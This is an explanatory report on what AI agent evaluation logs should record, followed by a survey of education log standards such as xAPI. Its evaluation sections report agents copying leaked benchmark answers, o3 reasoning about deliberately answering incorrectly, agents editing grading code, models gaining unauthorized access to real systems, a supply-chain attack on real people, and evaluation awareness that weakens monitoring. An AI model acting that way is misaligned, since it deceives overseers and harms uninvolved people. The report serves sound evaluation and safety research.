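The parts of a run that an analyst needs depend on the question. The execution alone may show that an agent did something skillful before failing. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, some agents wrote tests for their own code, and this was associated with better intermediate results even though agents rarely solved a whole task. To decide whether an agent cheated, the analyst also needs to know what the instructions allowed.

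### Instructions, model and scaffold

An agent can receive conflicting instructions from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider. These often include a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before anything else. In one evaluation that Kirgis and colleagues describe, the benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible, and the conflict reduced accuracy. To trace a wrong answer to such a conflict, an analyst needs a record of each piece of text and its origin, as well as the combined text that reached the model.

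Tool definitions should be recorded with the instructions because they are also part of the model's input. If the airline's refund tool is described as rejecting anything the policy forbids, an agent that requests a forbidden refund may be relying on the tool to reject it.

The choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, compares the benchmark team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code:

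| Model | Score with CORE-Agent | Score with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

The benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists one run for each combination, and its percentages are consistent with a set of 45 tasks. The drop for Opus 4.1 is therefore four tasks, which could be chance, but the gain for Opus 4.5 is 16. Kapoor is unsure of the cause. The newer models may be tuned to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may hinder stronger models even though they worked well for weaker ones. If the log recorded those instructions, someone could test the second explanation by removing them and rerunning the tasks.

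Changing the harness can also change scores. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares its old harness, Vivaria, with Inspect on the same tasks. Of the five models it ran on both, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, with o3's estimate at 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect. On a larger set of tasks, the estimates for three models barely differed between the harnesses. The effect may be small, but recording the harness and its version takes almost no effort.

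The log should also record the exact version of the model and its settings, such as temperature and the amount of reasoning allowed. The exact version matters because providers can sell several versions under similar names. Evaluators may be unable to find these details later. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

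*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) includes a compact record of one such setup, for an evaluation on Cybench. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent must find a hidden string called a flag. Each agent had ten attempts at every challenge, with reasoning switched on and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It could run Bash and Python in an isolated Linux system. The instructions described the challenges as cybersecurity tasks but didn't explicitly mention an evaluation.

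The record also includes the rule that agents could submit as many answers as they liked. Under such a rule, the log should keep every submission and its place in the run, because an agent that submits 200 guesses can get the same score as one that works out the flag.

Limits belong among the inputs because they affect the score. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis by Folkerts and colleagues in which performance on cyberattack tasks rose with the logarithm of the tokens used, up to 50 million:

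score ≈ a + b · log₁₀(tokens)

On such a curve, going from 5 million to 50 million tokens adds b to the score, as much as going from 500,000 to 5 million. A result with a limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore doesn't show what the agent could do with more, and without a record of the limit, readers can't tell that it may have lowered the score.

### The starting environment

Everything the agent can reach at the start of a run is an input, including things nobody meant to provide. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case from Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which agents on Cybench found online write-ups that contained the exact flags. In another evaluation, agents were supposed to answer factual questions through web research, but some opened the benchmark's dataset on a public site, noted in their reasoning that it was "a benchmark for testing AI systems",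 and copied the answers. Kahn, Kreuk and colleagues reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents had found future code in the benchmark's version history, which didn't require internet access.

In each case, an analyst has to establish that the answer was available and that the agent used it. A snapshot of the starting files can show that the answer was available, if it includes the version history. The tool calls show whether the agent used it. For web pages, the log should keep the address and the text that came back, because the page may change or disappear.

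The harness should measure network access and log it in its own field, instead of copying it from the task description. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

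Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had access, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of connected runs that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found no other case of similar severity.

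A field copied from the instructions would have read "no internet" for all four incidents. If the harness had tried to reach an outside address at the start of each run and logged the result, Anthropic could have identified the connected runs much more directly.

### Tool calls, errors and refusals

Once the agent starts, the log should record the exact input and output of each model call, and the arguments, result and any error of each tool call. Kirgis and colleagues report that in many agent evaluations, tool errors account for more than half of failed tasks.

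That figure doesn't show how many of those tasks agents would have passed with working tools, because an agent can recover from an error and then fail for another reason. Repairing the environment and rerunning the tasks gives better evidence. Researchers at Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems, installed Python packages missing from a cybersecurity benchmark's default scaffold, and performance rose by 10 percent. To make such a repair, evaluators need the text of the error, such as "command not found," which points to a missing program, rather than a field that records only "failed."

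The model also reads error messages, and may learn something from them that the evaluators didn't intend. In AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages contained the full path of the evaluation's files, including a folder called "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in an evaluation. Researchers discovered this only later, according to Dubois and colleagues, who credit Meng and colleagues at Transluce. An agent that refuses a harmful request after reading such a message may be refusing because it has recognized a test. If the log includes the exact messages, an analyst can compare refusal rates between runs with and without the path.

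On capability tests, refusals can make a model look less able than it is. Wynne and Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute found that they had been underestimating models on a cybersecurity evaluation because the grader counted two kinds of refusal as failures. In some runs the model refused outright and ended the attempt. In others it stopped engaging with the task without openly refusing, which Kirgis and colleagues call a soft refusal.

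Dubois and colleagues show how hard refusals can be to find. After models scored unexpectedly low on hacking challenges, they built a scanner, an automated search for a pattern in logs, that looked for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" in the models' messages. It found a few refusals, but models worded them in many ways, and it missed some clear refusals that contained none of these phrases. A log should keep the complete output so that someone can build a better scanner. It should also keep the reason each model call ended, in case the provider's safety filter, rather than the model, stopped the answer.

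### Sub-agents and human operators

Pilditch and colleagues analyze a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The main agent made 554 tool calls, started sub-agents 79 times and received 57 messages from a human operator. The run generated about 13 million tokens, and a log of the main agent alone would have left out the 89 percent that came from the sub-agents' work.

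Pilditch and colleagues' tool for reading long runs, Transect, can use language models to sort sub-agents by role, based on the main agent's instructions. They caution that a sub-agent may have done something different. If the airline's main agent asks a sub-agent to check whether R17 qualifies for a refund, and the sub-agent pays it, sorting by instructions alone would still put the sub-agent under "checking". The log therefore needs each sub-agent's instructions, its own trajectory, and what it sent back.

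The log should also record the content of people's messages, not just the number of them. The operator in this run was available to solve operational problems but not to direct the research. Readers need the text of the 57 messages to check whether the operator kept to that role. If one of them had suggested an experiment, the agent would deserve less credit for running it.

### What the model saw after a compaction

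A model can take in only a limited amount of text in one call. When a long run approaches that limit, the scaffold or the model provider shortens the earlier messages, often by replacing them with a summary. This is called context compaction, and it happened eight times in the run that Pilditch and colleagues analyze. Someone who reads the full conversation afterward sees text that compaction had removed from the model's input.

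Suppose the airline's agent reads the refund policy early in a long conversation about several bookings. The scaffold compacts the conversation once before the customer asks about R17.

| Model call | What the full conversation contains | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The policy, with its 24-hour limit | The same text |
| 60 | The policy and everything since | A summary, which includes "refunds allowed soon after booking" |
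| 61 | All of that, plus the request to refund R17 | The summary and the request |

At call 61, the agent looks up the booking, sees that it is 30 hours old, and pays the refund. The exact limit was no longer in its input, but an analyst with only the full conversation would conclude that the agent ignored a rule it could see. If the airline blames the model, it may switch to another one and have the same problem, since the fault lies in how the scaffold preserves policies. The model may still be partly at fault, though, because scaffolds often have the model write the summary.

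The evidence rule from the specification table also gives the wrong answer here, because it only requires the agent to open the booking and the policy before it changes any balance, and this agent did both. For long runs, the rule should also require the policy's text to still be in the input of the call that requested the payment.

To test whether the compaction caused the payment, evaluators could repeat the decision several times with the summary and several times with the original policy text restored. If the agent makes the payment only when given the summary, the missing limit is the likely cause. Evaluators need the exact input from the original run to make this comparison. Transect shows compactions on its timeline so reviewers can see whether an agent's behavior changed near one. This helps them choose which decisions to test, but the timing of a change could be a coincidence.

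Saving the whole input of every call stores the same text many times. In the earlier example of ten calls that each wrote 1,000 tokens, the model read 45,000 tokens to write 10,000. Evaluators can instead store each message once, give it an identifier, and save the ordered list of identifiers for each call. A compaction adds one message, the summary, and later lists omit the messages it replaced. The same method covers smaller edits by the scaffold, such as trimming a long tool result or leaving out earlier reasoning.

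If a provider compacts the conversation on its own servers and doesn't return the compacted text, the log can at least mark where this happened. Analysts should then avoid claims about which earlier messages the model still had in its context.

### Reasoning text and its limits

Many models write out reasoning before they answer or call a tool. Evaluators who run an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) can save all of this text. With a hosted model, the provider decides whether to return the full reasoning, a summary or nothing. In 2025, for example, DeepSeek's service returned the full reasoning of its R1 model, while OpenAI offered only summaries for its reasoning models.

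Policies on sharing a model's reasoning differ between providers and can change from one model to the next, so the log should state what kind of reasoning text it holds for each call. A blank field could mean that the model wrote no reasoning, the provider withheld it, or the software failed to save it. If the provider reports the number of reasoning tokens, a count above zero shows that the model wrote some. The log should label summaries because they can omit the sentence an analyst is looking for, and nobody should quote them as the model's own words.

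Without reasoning text, evaluators have much less evidence about intent. In tests by Schoen and colleagues, which Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and "should intentionally answer incorrectly". From the answers alone, this would look like ignorance of physics. In another case, o3 considered underperforming and then answered honestly, so its answers alone would not show that it had considered underperforming.

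Evaluators without access to an agent's reasoning can still describe what it did and change the task to see what affects its behavior. If scores rise when they remove any hint of a penalty for doing well, the earlier low scores were probably not due to a lack of knowledge.

Even when the reasoning is available, it doesn't prove what caused an action. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that the targets trust) on real people who had no part in the evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the incident by rebuilding the evaluation as a simulation. As in the original run, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, and the justifications it gave were invalid.

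Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. This makes it doubtful that a mistaken belief explains the attack, as the model's reasoning would suggest if taken at face value, although a model's answer to a direct question may not match what guided it during the task. The researchers found similar results in models from other providers. They advise evaluators to count such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the reasoning mentions a simulation.

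Reasoning can also be wrong about simple facts, so analysts should rely on tool calls and their results to establish what happened. They can treat the reasoning as a hypothesis about why it happened, and test that hypothesis by changing the factor given as the reason.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested often appears only in its reasoning, because it need not lead to any distinctive action. Such a suspicion makes the test weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use, since a model that behaves well when it suspects it is being observed may behave differently when it doesn't. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how one AI agent typically monitors another by reviewing both its actions and its reasoning text. A monitor that received only the actions could easily miss the suspicion. The institute's technical report, *Evidence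 & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Some awareness of a test doesn't appear in the reasoning either. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique of Anthropic's system card (its safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.2, cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness that a model puts into words from awareness visible only in its internal activity. Anthropic had investigators examine transcripts from its automated behavioral audit with interpretability tools, which read signs of what a model represents internally. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or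 more in 43 percent of transcripts, and Opus 5.5 did in 36 percent.

The 43 percent excludes transcripts scored 2 to 5, where the evidence was weak or the awareness was unrelated to anything the model did. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Log designers therefore can't assume that a model didn't suspect a test just because its reasoning doesn't mention one. Readouts of internal activity would help, but evaluators who can reach a model only through its provider's service usually can't produce them.

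### The submission and the grade

At the end of a run, the log should keep the complete submission, the reason the run stopped, and everything the grader used to reach its decision. Later reviewers may want to judge the submission by stricter standards than the grader did, which they can't do if the log records only that it passed. For instance, Whitfill and colleagues found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed, often because of poor code quality.

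Graders make mistakes too, and CORE-Bench is a well-documented case. Its designers had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a 95 percent prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95 percent of the time. For three runs with average x̄ and standard deviation s, the usual formula is:

x̄ ± 4.30 · s · √(1 + 1/3) ≈ x̄ ± 4.97 · s

If the three runs give identical results, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number. An agent then fails if its computer rounds differently and changes the last decimal place of its answer. Kapoor reports that this happened in some tasks and that others had instructions with more than one valid reading. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, marked eight of these tasks as correct, and removed a ninth task because a dataset it needed was no longer online. The score rose from 78 to 95 percent.

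The original score corresponds to 35 passes and 10 failures in 45 tasks. If eight failures became passes and the removed task was also a failure, only one failure should remain, but Kapoor reports two. The totals match if the automatic grader had passed the agent on the removed task, leaving 42 passes in 44 tasks, or 95.5 percent, as on the leaderboard. A record of each grading decision would show how that task was graded.

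These errors had gone unnoticed partly because the best agent scored only around 20 percent when the benchmark came out, so a few correct answers graded as failures were hard to spot among the real failures. Kapoor also mentions that τ-Bench counted empty responses as successes. That kind of error is easy to find in a log that shows each submission next to its grade.

A scoring bug also affected HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses to measure autonomous work. Kirgis and colleagues, citing a post by METR, report that the bug led to a 16 percent underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53 of the original 170, generally because a description was confusing, agents could easily exploit the task, or the scoring function had errors.

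Evaluators who keep the grader's input can often rescore old runs with a corrected scoring function, even if the model is no longer available. They need new runs if the task's instructions have changed.

If the grader is a language model with a rubric, the log should include the model's version, the prompt, the rubric, and the grader's explanation, because the same grader can reach different decisions on the same submission. For questions about the live web, the log should also include the expected answer and its date. Over half the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web search, changed in some way within a year.

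Agents have also changed evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of their performance. Evaluators should run the grader where the agent can't edit it, and log a hash of the grader's code (a short value that changes if the code does) to detect tampering.

### Minimum, recommended and purpose-specific fields

An analyst needs the minimum fields in this table to know what the evaluators tested, follow what the agent did, and check the score. The recommended fields help to explain a result or repeat the run. The fields in the last column are worth recording only for certain claims. For example, state diffs matter when a claim covers changes that the agent might undo. Every event also needs the identifiers and timing fields described earlier.

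| Part of the run | Minimum | Recommended | For particular purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Task text, all available prompts, tool definitions | The origin of each piece of text | Task variant, to test a rival explanation |
| Model and scaffold | Exact model version, settings, scaffold and harness versions | Scaffold code, provider, date of the run | Token probabilities, to estimate how close the agent came to another choice |
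| Limits | Limits on tokens, time, steps and submissions | Whether the agent knew about them | Intermediate scores, to estimate results under a tighter limit |
| Environment | Identifier of the starting version, measured network access | Full starting snapshot, including version history | State diffs, for forbidden or temporary changes; network traffic, for security incidents |
| Model calls | Complete output, reason the call ended, a way to rebuild the exact input | Token counts and retries | Repeated calls from the same input, to test what caused a decision |
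| Reasoning | Text if available, and whether it is full, summarized or withheld | Number of reasoning tokens | Readouts of internal activity, for unstated awareness of testing |
| Tool calls | Name, arguments, full result, exact error text | Address and contents of each web page opened | Actions inside programs that the agent wrote, if one call can change many records |
| Compactions | Where each one happened, and the new text if available | The prompt for the summary, and which model wrote it | Results with the original text restored, to test the effect of the compaction |
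| Sub-agents and people | Instructions, trajectory and returned result of each sub-agent; every human message | Role and permissions of each participant | Access to shared files, to trace how information spread |
| Submission | Complete final submission, reason the run stopped | Every earlier submission | Expert review, for quality beyond correctness |
| Grading | Grader version, its input, the rubric or expected answer, the decision on each task | The judge's explanation, a hash of the grader's code | Repeated or human grading, to estimate the grader's error rate |

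## xAPI and other log standards from education

Designers who have listed the fields a log needs still have to decide how to write them down. One developer might record a refund as 240, another as "$240.00" and a third as 24,000 cents. A log standard settles some of these choices in advance so that one team's software can read another team's log. It can fix up to four things:

- the syntax, meaning which fields an event has and what type of data goes in each
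- the vocabulary, meaning the names of events and their definitions
- the transport, meaning how the running assessment sends events to a store
- the storage, meaning what the store must keep, return or refuse

A standard doesn't specify which events must be logged to support a claim, or in how much detail. A log of Run C, in which the agent declined without opening the booking, could conform to a standard even if the software never recorded reads.

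### From SCORM to an international standard

The best-known standard for logging learning activities is the Experience API, or xAPI. It grew out of SCORM, the Sharable Content Object Reference Model, a widely used standard for running online courses on different learning platforms. *Applying standards to systematize learning analytics in serious games* (Serrano-Laguna, Martínez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2016) describes SCORM as designed mainly to capture results. A course can report whether a learner finished, whether they passed, and what they scored. SCORM also has fields for interactions during the course, but many platforms didn't make that data available for analysis.

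The Advanced Distributed Learning (ADL) Initiative, a US Department of Defense program, maintains SCORM. According to a history published by Dublin Core, a metadata organization, ADL asked in 2011 for proposals to modernize SCORM. Rustici Software won the contract and started Project Tin Can, in which it interviewed people who worked in e-learning and then wrote the first specification. Version 1.0 of xAPI followed in April 2013.

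IEEE (2023), the engineering association, approved a revised version of xAPI on March 30, 2023 and published it that October as IEEE 9274.1.1-2023. ADL Initiative's *xAPI Officially Becomes a Published IEEE Standard* (2023) also calls this version xAPI 2.0. In October 2025 the same text became an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 39274-1-1:2025, through a fast-track procedure described in ISO's *Learning technology* (2025). Its status as a standard is a reason to expect compatible software, but not evidence that logs in this format support good measurement. IEEE warns in the published text that it doesn't independently test the information in its standards.

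### What a statement contains

In xAPI, each log event is a statement, such as "Mary completed Cybersecurity 101". The software writes it in JSON, a text format made of named fields, and sends it over the web to a database called a learning record store. ADL Initiative's *Experience API* (2013), as revised in version 1.0.3, defines the parts:

| Part | Status | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Required | The person, system or group that the statement is about |
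| Verb | Required | What the actor did |
| Object | Required | What the actor did it to: an activity, a person or system, or another statement |
| Result | Optional | The outcome, such as a score, a response or a duration |
| Context | Optional | The surrounding situation, such as the session, the platform or the instructor |
| Timestamp | Optional | When the event happened |

Every verb has a unique identifier, which carries its meaning, and usually a display word for people to read. The English word "fired" could refer to a weapon, a kiln or an employee, so each meaning needs its own identifier. Analysis software must not group statements by the display word.

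Designers can add their own fields, called extensions, to the result, the context and the definition of an activity. ADL Initiative's *ADL xAPI RMF Accreditation Project (xRAP)* (2021), a report on the draft of version 2.0, explains that a store must reject a statement that has invented fields where the standard doesn't allow extensions.

xAPI's rules about timestamps can distort process indicators. In version 1.0.3, a timestamp can represent the start, middle or end of an experience. When several agents work at once, this ambiguity could reverse the apparent order of a policy lookup and a payment, so designers should state which moment they mean. If a statement arrives without a timestamp, the draft of version 2.0 requires the store to fill in the time of storage. A game that ran offline and uploaded statements without timestamps an hour later would appear to have taken place entirely during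 the upload.

A store may also truncate durations to hundredths of a second. The 2.025-second visit in Job Search would become 2.02 seconds, which hardly matters, but a 4-millisecond database lookup would become zero.

A less obvious problem is that stores may round large numbers. Version 1.0.3 only requires them to keep numbers to the precision of a 32-bit floating-point number, which is about seven significant digits. Programmers often write times as milliseconds since 1970, now about 1.8 trillion. Near that value, 32-bit numbers are 131,072 milliseconds apart, or about 131 seconds. If a designer put such times in an extension, a store with the minimum precision could record the same time for Run B's refund and its reversal 40 seconds later. The standard timestamp field avoids this because it holds text.

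### Run B's refund as a statement

The refund that the agent issued at 12.0 seconds in Run B could look like this, if the run began at exactly 10:00:

```json
{
  "id": "6f1c2a9e-3b47-4d0a-9c55-2e8b7d1f0a12",
  "actor": {
    "objectType": "Agent",
    "name": "Airline refund agent",
    "mbox": "mailto:refund-agent-3@example.com"
  },
  "verb": {
    "id": "urn:example:verb:refunded",
    "display": { "en-US": "refunded" }
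  },
  "object": {
    "objectType": "Activity",
    "id": "urn:example:booking:R17"
  },
  "result": {
    "extensions": {
      "urn:example:amount-usd": 240,
      "urn:example:payment-status": "completed"
    }
  },
  "context": {
    "registration": "b2d4c7e0-58a1-4f36-8e19-07c3a65d92fb",
    "extensions": {
      "urn:example:position-in-run": 3,
      "urn:example:booking-age-hours": 30
    }
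  },
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T10:00:12Z"
}
```

In xAPI, an "Agent" is any individual person or system with an identifier, such as an email address or an account. It doesn't have to be an AI agent. The customer and the payment server would also be Agents, so an analyst can't tell from the statement's actor field that a language model made the payment.

The identifier is supposed to refer to only one Agent, ever. If the airline replaced the model but kept the address, the store would combine both models' records under one actor. Evaluators can avoid this by creating a new identifier for each combination of model and scaffold and recording the exact versions in the context.

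The registration is an identifier shared by all the statements from one run. The extensions hold the position in the run and the age of the booking, because xAPI has no standard fields for them. Without the age of the booking, an analyst couldn't tell from this statement that the refund broke the policy.

The example omits the optional "success" field, which shows whether the actor's attempt succeeded. The payment went through, but the agent should not have made it, so one programmer might write "true" and another "false". A field for the payment's status is clearer.

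The customer's identity could also go in the context. Version 1.0.3 has context fields for an instructor and a team, and the draft of version 2.0 adds a list for any other people or systems involved, each with a role.

### Correcting statements without editing them

No one can edit a statement in a store. To correct a mistake, an authorized program sends a second statement with the reserved verb "voided" and the identifier of the faulty one. The faulty statement stays in the store, but analysts should disregard it. If a bug had recorded the refund as 2,400 dollars, the evaluators could void that statement and send a corrected one. They can't void the voiding statement, so to restore the original they have to send it again under a new identifier.

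Voiding is only for errors in the record. The agent reversed the refund at 52.0 seconds, but the first payment had still happened, and voiding its statement would hide the violation. The log should instead contain a new statement with a verb such as "reversed". Its object can be a reference to the refund statement, which identifies the reversed payment.

Voiding can also fail without warning. In the draft of version 2.0, a store must accept a voiding statement even if it can't find the statement to be voided. This is useful when statements arrive out of order, but a mistyped identifier may produce no error and leave the faulty statement in force. Evaluators should query the store afterward to check that the right statement was voided.

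The rule against editing has some exceptions. A statement can point to a separate description of the activity, and that description can change later. If the airline's evaluators stored the refund policy only in such a description, an analyst might later read a different policy from the one that applied during the run. The evaluators should put the version of the policy in the statement itself.

### A shared vocabulary for games

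The xAPI specification reserves the verb "voided" and leaves all others for users to define. Users in the same field can agree on a profile, which is a set of verbs, activity types and extensions with fixed meanings. The best-documented example for assessment designers is the profile for serious games, which are games with a purpose beyond entertainment. ADL Initiative's *A Serious Games Profile for xAPI* (2016) credits the research mainly to a team at the Complutense University of Madrid.

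To find out what such a profile should cover, Serrano-Laguna and colleagues went through 120 papers from an earlier review and found 14 games that tracked what players did. All 14 logged events as they occurred instead of saving the game's state at regular intervals. The team sorted the common events by the kind of thing they acted on:

| Target | Meaning | Actions | What an analyst can compute |
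|---|---|---|---|
| Completable | A unit of progress, such as a level or quest | Start, progress, complete | Times completed, time to complete |
| Alternative | A set of options from which the player picks one | Select, unlock | Options chosen or unlocked |
| Meaningful variable | A value that matters in the game, such as a score | Set | Final value, changes over time |

In xAPI, "start" becomes the verb "initialized" and "select" becomes "selected". The profile records a change in a variable in the result of the statement about the event that caused it. If a player completes a level and earns 500 points, the new score goes in the result of the completion statement. If the game logged the completion and the score as two events, an analyst would have to work out what had caused the score to change. For the same reason, a statement about the airline's refund is a good place to record the balances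 before and after it.

Serrano-Laguna and colleagues tried the profile in Countrix, a timed geography quiz they built for the purpose. When a player picks a wrong answer, the game sends a statement with the verb "selected", the question as its object and the player's remaining time in the result. The trial showed that the profile could represent a simple game, but xAPI didn't cover the step in which the game asks permission to send data, so the team had to design it from scratch.

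They also found the statements wordy. Each one should make sense by itself, so a sequence repeats the same details many times. The refund statement above takes about 700 characters, while a row of the log from Save Patch, the fractions game, takes only a few dozen. At 700 characters each, the 400,000 rows that Kerr and Chung describe for 135 players would take about 280 megabytes. Serrano-Laguna and colleagues suggest sending compact data and converting it to full statements in the store or on request. For an AI agent, this overhead probably matters less, since the text the model reads and writes is usually much longer than the statements.

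Countrix also uses a shared term in its own way. The profile defines "health" as the player's remaining health, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Countrix uses it for the time left to answer questions. This makes sense in the game because a player who runs out of time loses. But an analyst who compared average "health" in Countrix and an adventure game would be comparing remaining time with a character's physical condition.

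Designers can add their own verbs and targets for anything the profile lacks. Serrano-Laguna and colleagues caution against adding too many, because standard analysis tools can't interpret them. They also found the existing xAPI tools too general to analyze a specialized vocabulary, so a profile needs enough users to make building better tools worthwhile. The trial involved one game and its own designers, so it couldn't test whether independent teams would apply the terms consistently.

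### Valid logs that nobody can compare

xAPI fixes so little vocabulary that two logs can both conform to it and still be impossible to compare. Suppose three teams each record Run B and then count refunds by searching for the first team's verb, "refunded".

| Team | Statements in the log | Refunds found |
|---|---|---|
| First | The agent refunded booking R17; the agent reversed the refund | 1 |
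| Second | The agent called issue_refund; the agent called reverse_refund | 0 |
| Third | The agent completed the refund request for R17 | 0 |

All three logs can be valid xAPI. An analyst with the second team's documentation could translate that team's tool calls into the first team's verbs. Translation wouldn't help with the third log, because it records the whole request as a single statement that leaves out the forbidden payment.

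Even when two teams use the same verb, they may mean different events by it. One might write "refunded" when the agent requests a payment, and the other only when the money moves. If each team created its own identifier for the verb, software should treat the two as different verbs, so the analyst at least has a warning. If both used the same identifier without agreeing on the definition, their counts would look comparable when they weren't.

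A profile can prevent these problems if it defines both the verbs and when software must send them. An IEEE project, the *Standard for JavaScript Object Notation for Linked Data (JSON-LD) for Application Profiles*, aims to standardize how communities write profiles and covers a format for their concepts, templates and patterns. IEEE authorized the project in March 2021 and still lists it as active rather than as a published standard. Once finished, the standard should make profiles easier for software to read, but each community will still have to agree on its own terms.

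ADL offers a public test suite for learning record stores. Passing it is good evidence that a store handles statements correctly, but the suite can't detect when a game fails to send a statement that an evidence rule needs. Not all researchers who work with game data have adopted xAPI. Gagnon and colleagues, for example, reviewed the existing efforts and then proposed a separate architecture, which underlies Open Game Data.

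### Caliper, XES and tables

Caliper, developed by the IMS Global consortium, resembles xAPI in that each event has an actor, an action and an object, but IMS controls the vocabulary. Caliper has a "metric profile" for each kind of learning activity, such as reading an e-book or taking a quiz, and the profile determines which events the software can send. Serrano-Laguna and colleagues decided against Caliper because its first version had no profile for games, and only IMS could approve a new one. Their account dates from 2016, so designers should check what the current version covers. For an ordinary quiz, central control is an advantage because different platforms are more likely to record the activity in the same way.

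The eXtensible Event Stream (XES) is a format for archiving event logs so that different analysis tools can read them. IEEE standardized it as IEEE 1849-2016. An XES file contains both the events and a description of how they are stored, and *Log and Process Data* describes it as the most attractive format for exchange between tools. However, researchers who don't know XES can't read or check the data without extra software. This is a problem in assessment, where a subject expert may be the only person who would notice that a page has the wrong name.

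The Universal Log Format is simpler. It has one table for each type of event, with columns for only the fields that type needs. A single table for all events would have many empty cells. Suppose a log has ten types of event, which share four fields and each have four more of their own. A single table would need 4 + 10 × 4 = 44 columns, and each row would fill only eight of them, leaving 82 percent of the cells empty. Ten separate tables would have eight columns each, with empty cells only where a field is optional.

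Researchers can save these tables in the formats of common statistics programs, and data archives can apply their usual procedures, such as replacing participants' identifiers. Anyone who needs the whole sequence can merge the tables and sort them by time. But if two events have the same timestamp, the sort can't recover their order, so every table should include the event's position in the run. Fields that contain lists also need their own tables. For example, if one tool call changes the seats of five passengers, the passengers go in a separate table linked to that call.

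The R package LogFSM, which reconstructs process states from events, can produce both XES and tables from the same log, so a designer doesn't have to choose between them.

### The ETS data model and the evidence trace file

Researchers at ETS designed a log format specifically for games and simulations used as assessments. Hao, Smith and colleagues (2016) argue in *Taming Log Files From Game/Simulation-Based Assessments* that efficient analysis requires both a well-structured log and a set of methods for analyzing it. They propose a general data model written as an XML schema, a set of rules that a program can use to check a file's structure.

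An earlier patent application describes a model of this kind in detail. In Hao, Mislevy and colleagues (2015), in *Systems and Methods for Designing, Parsing and Mining of Game Log Files*, the basic unit is a session, which contains a list of events. Most of its fields have a counterpart in xAPI:

| Information | ETS model | xAPI |
|---|---|---|
| Which run | Session and attempt identifiers | Registration, in the context |
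| Who acted | Event performer | Actor |
| What happened | Event identifier | Verb |
| What it happened to | Event target | Object |
| What came of it | Event result | Result |
| Where in the game | Event scene | Context |
| When | Start time and optional end time | Timestamp, and an optional duration in the result |

In the example from the application, a test taker opens a hotel room door between 10:20:36 and 10:22:46. The result is that the door is open and the player is in the room. The event doesn't include the 130-second duration because an analyst can calculate it from the two times. Hao and colleagues recommend recording such basic elements and deriving the rest later, except for anything that is easy to record during the game but hard to reconstruct afterward.

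The session belongs to the test taker, but each event can have a different performer, such as a character in the game or the system itself. In the airline example, if a background program changed a booking during the agent's session, the log would list the program as the performer of that event. An analyst would be less likely to blame the agent for the change.

Before any analysis, a validator checks whether the file has the structure the schema requires and marks it as suitable or unsuitable. This detects a missing field, but it wouldn't detect an error such as the software writing R71 instead of R17.

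The specification for Hao and Mislevy's evidence trace file, introduced earlier, covers content as well as structure, because designers and scoring experts decide what evidence the file must contain. For the airline agent, they would draw these requirements from the table of claims, rival explanations, events and evidence rules. A file without the booking lookups would not meet the specification, even if its syntax were correct.

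Hao and Mislevy suggest using the same structure for ordinary computer-based tests, to record timing, changed answers and the use of tools such as an on-screen calculator. It can also pass information from one stage of an analysis to the next. Its main disadvantage is the extra work at the start, because experts have to agree on the evidence before developers can finish the software. It also doesn't make results from different organizations comparable unless those organizations agree on a common specification.

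### When to use each one

| Standard or format | Built for | The sensible choice when |
|---|---|---|
| xAPI | Collecting many kinds of learning activity in a shared store | Several platforms must report to one store, and the teams can agree on a profile |
| Caliper | Measuring common learning activities in a consistent way | The platforms already use it and an existing metric profile covers the task |
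| XES | Exchanging and archiving event logs | Analysts plan to use tools that read it |
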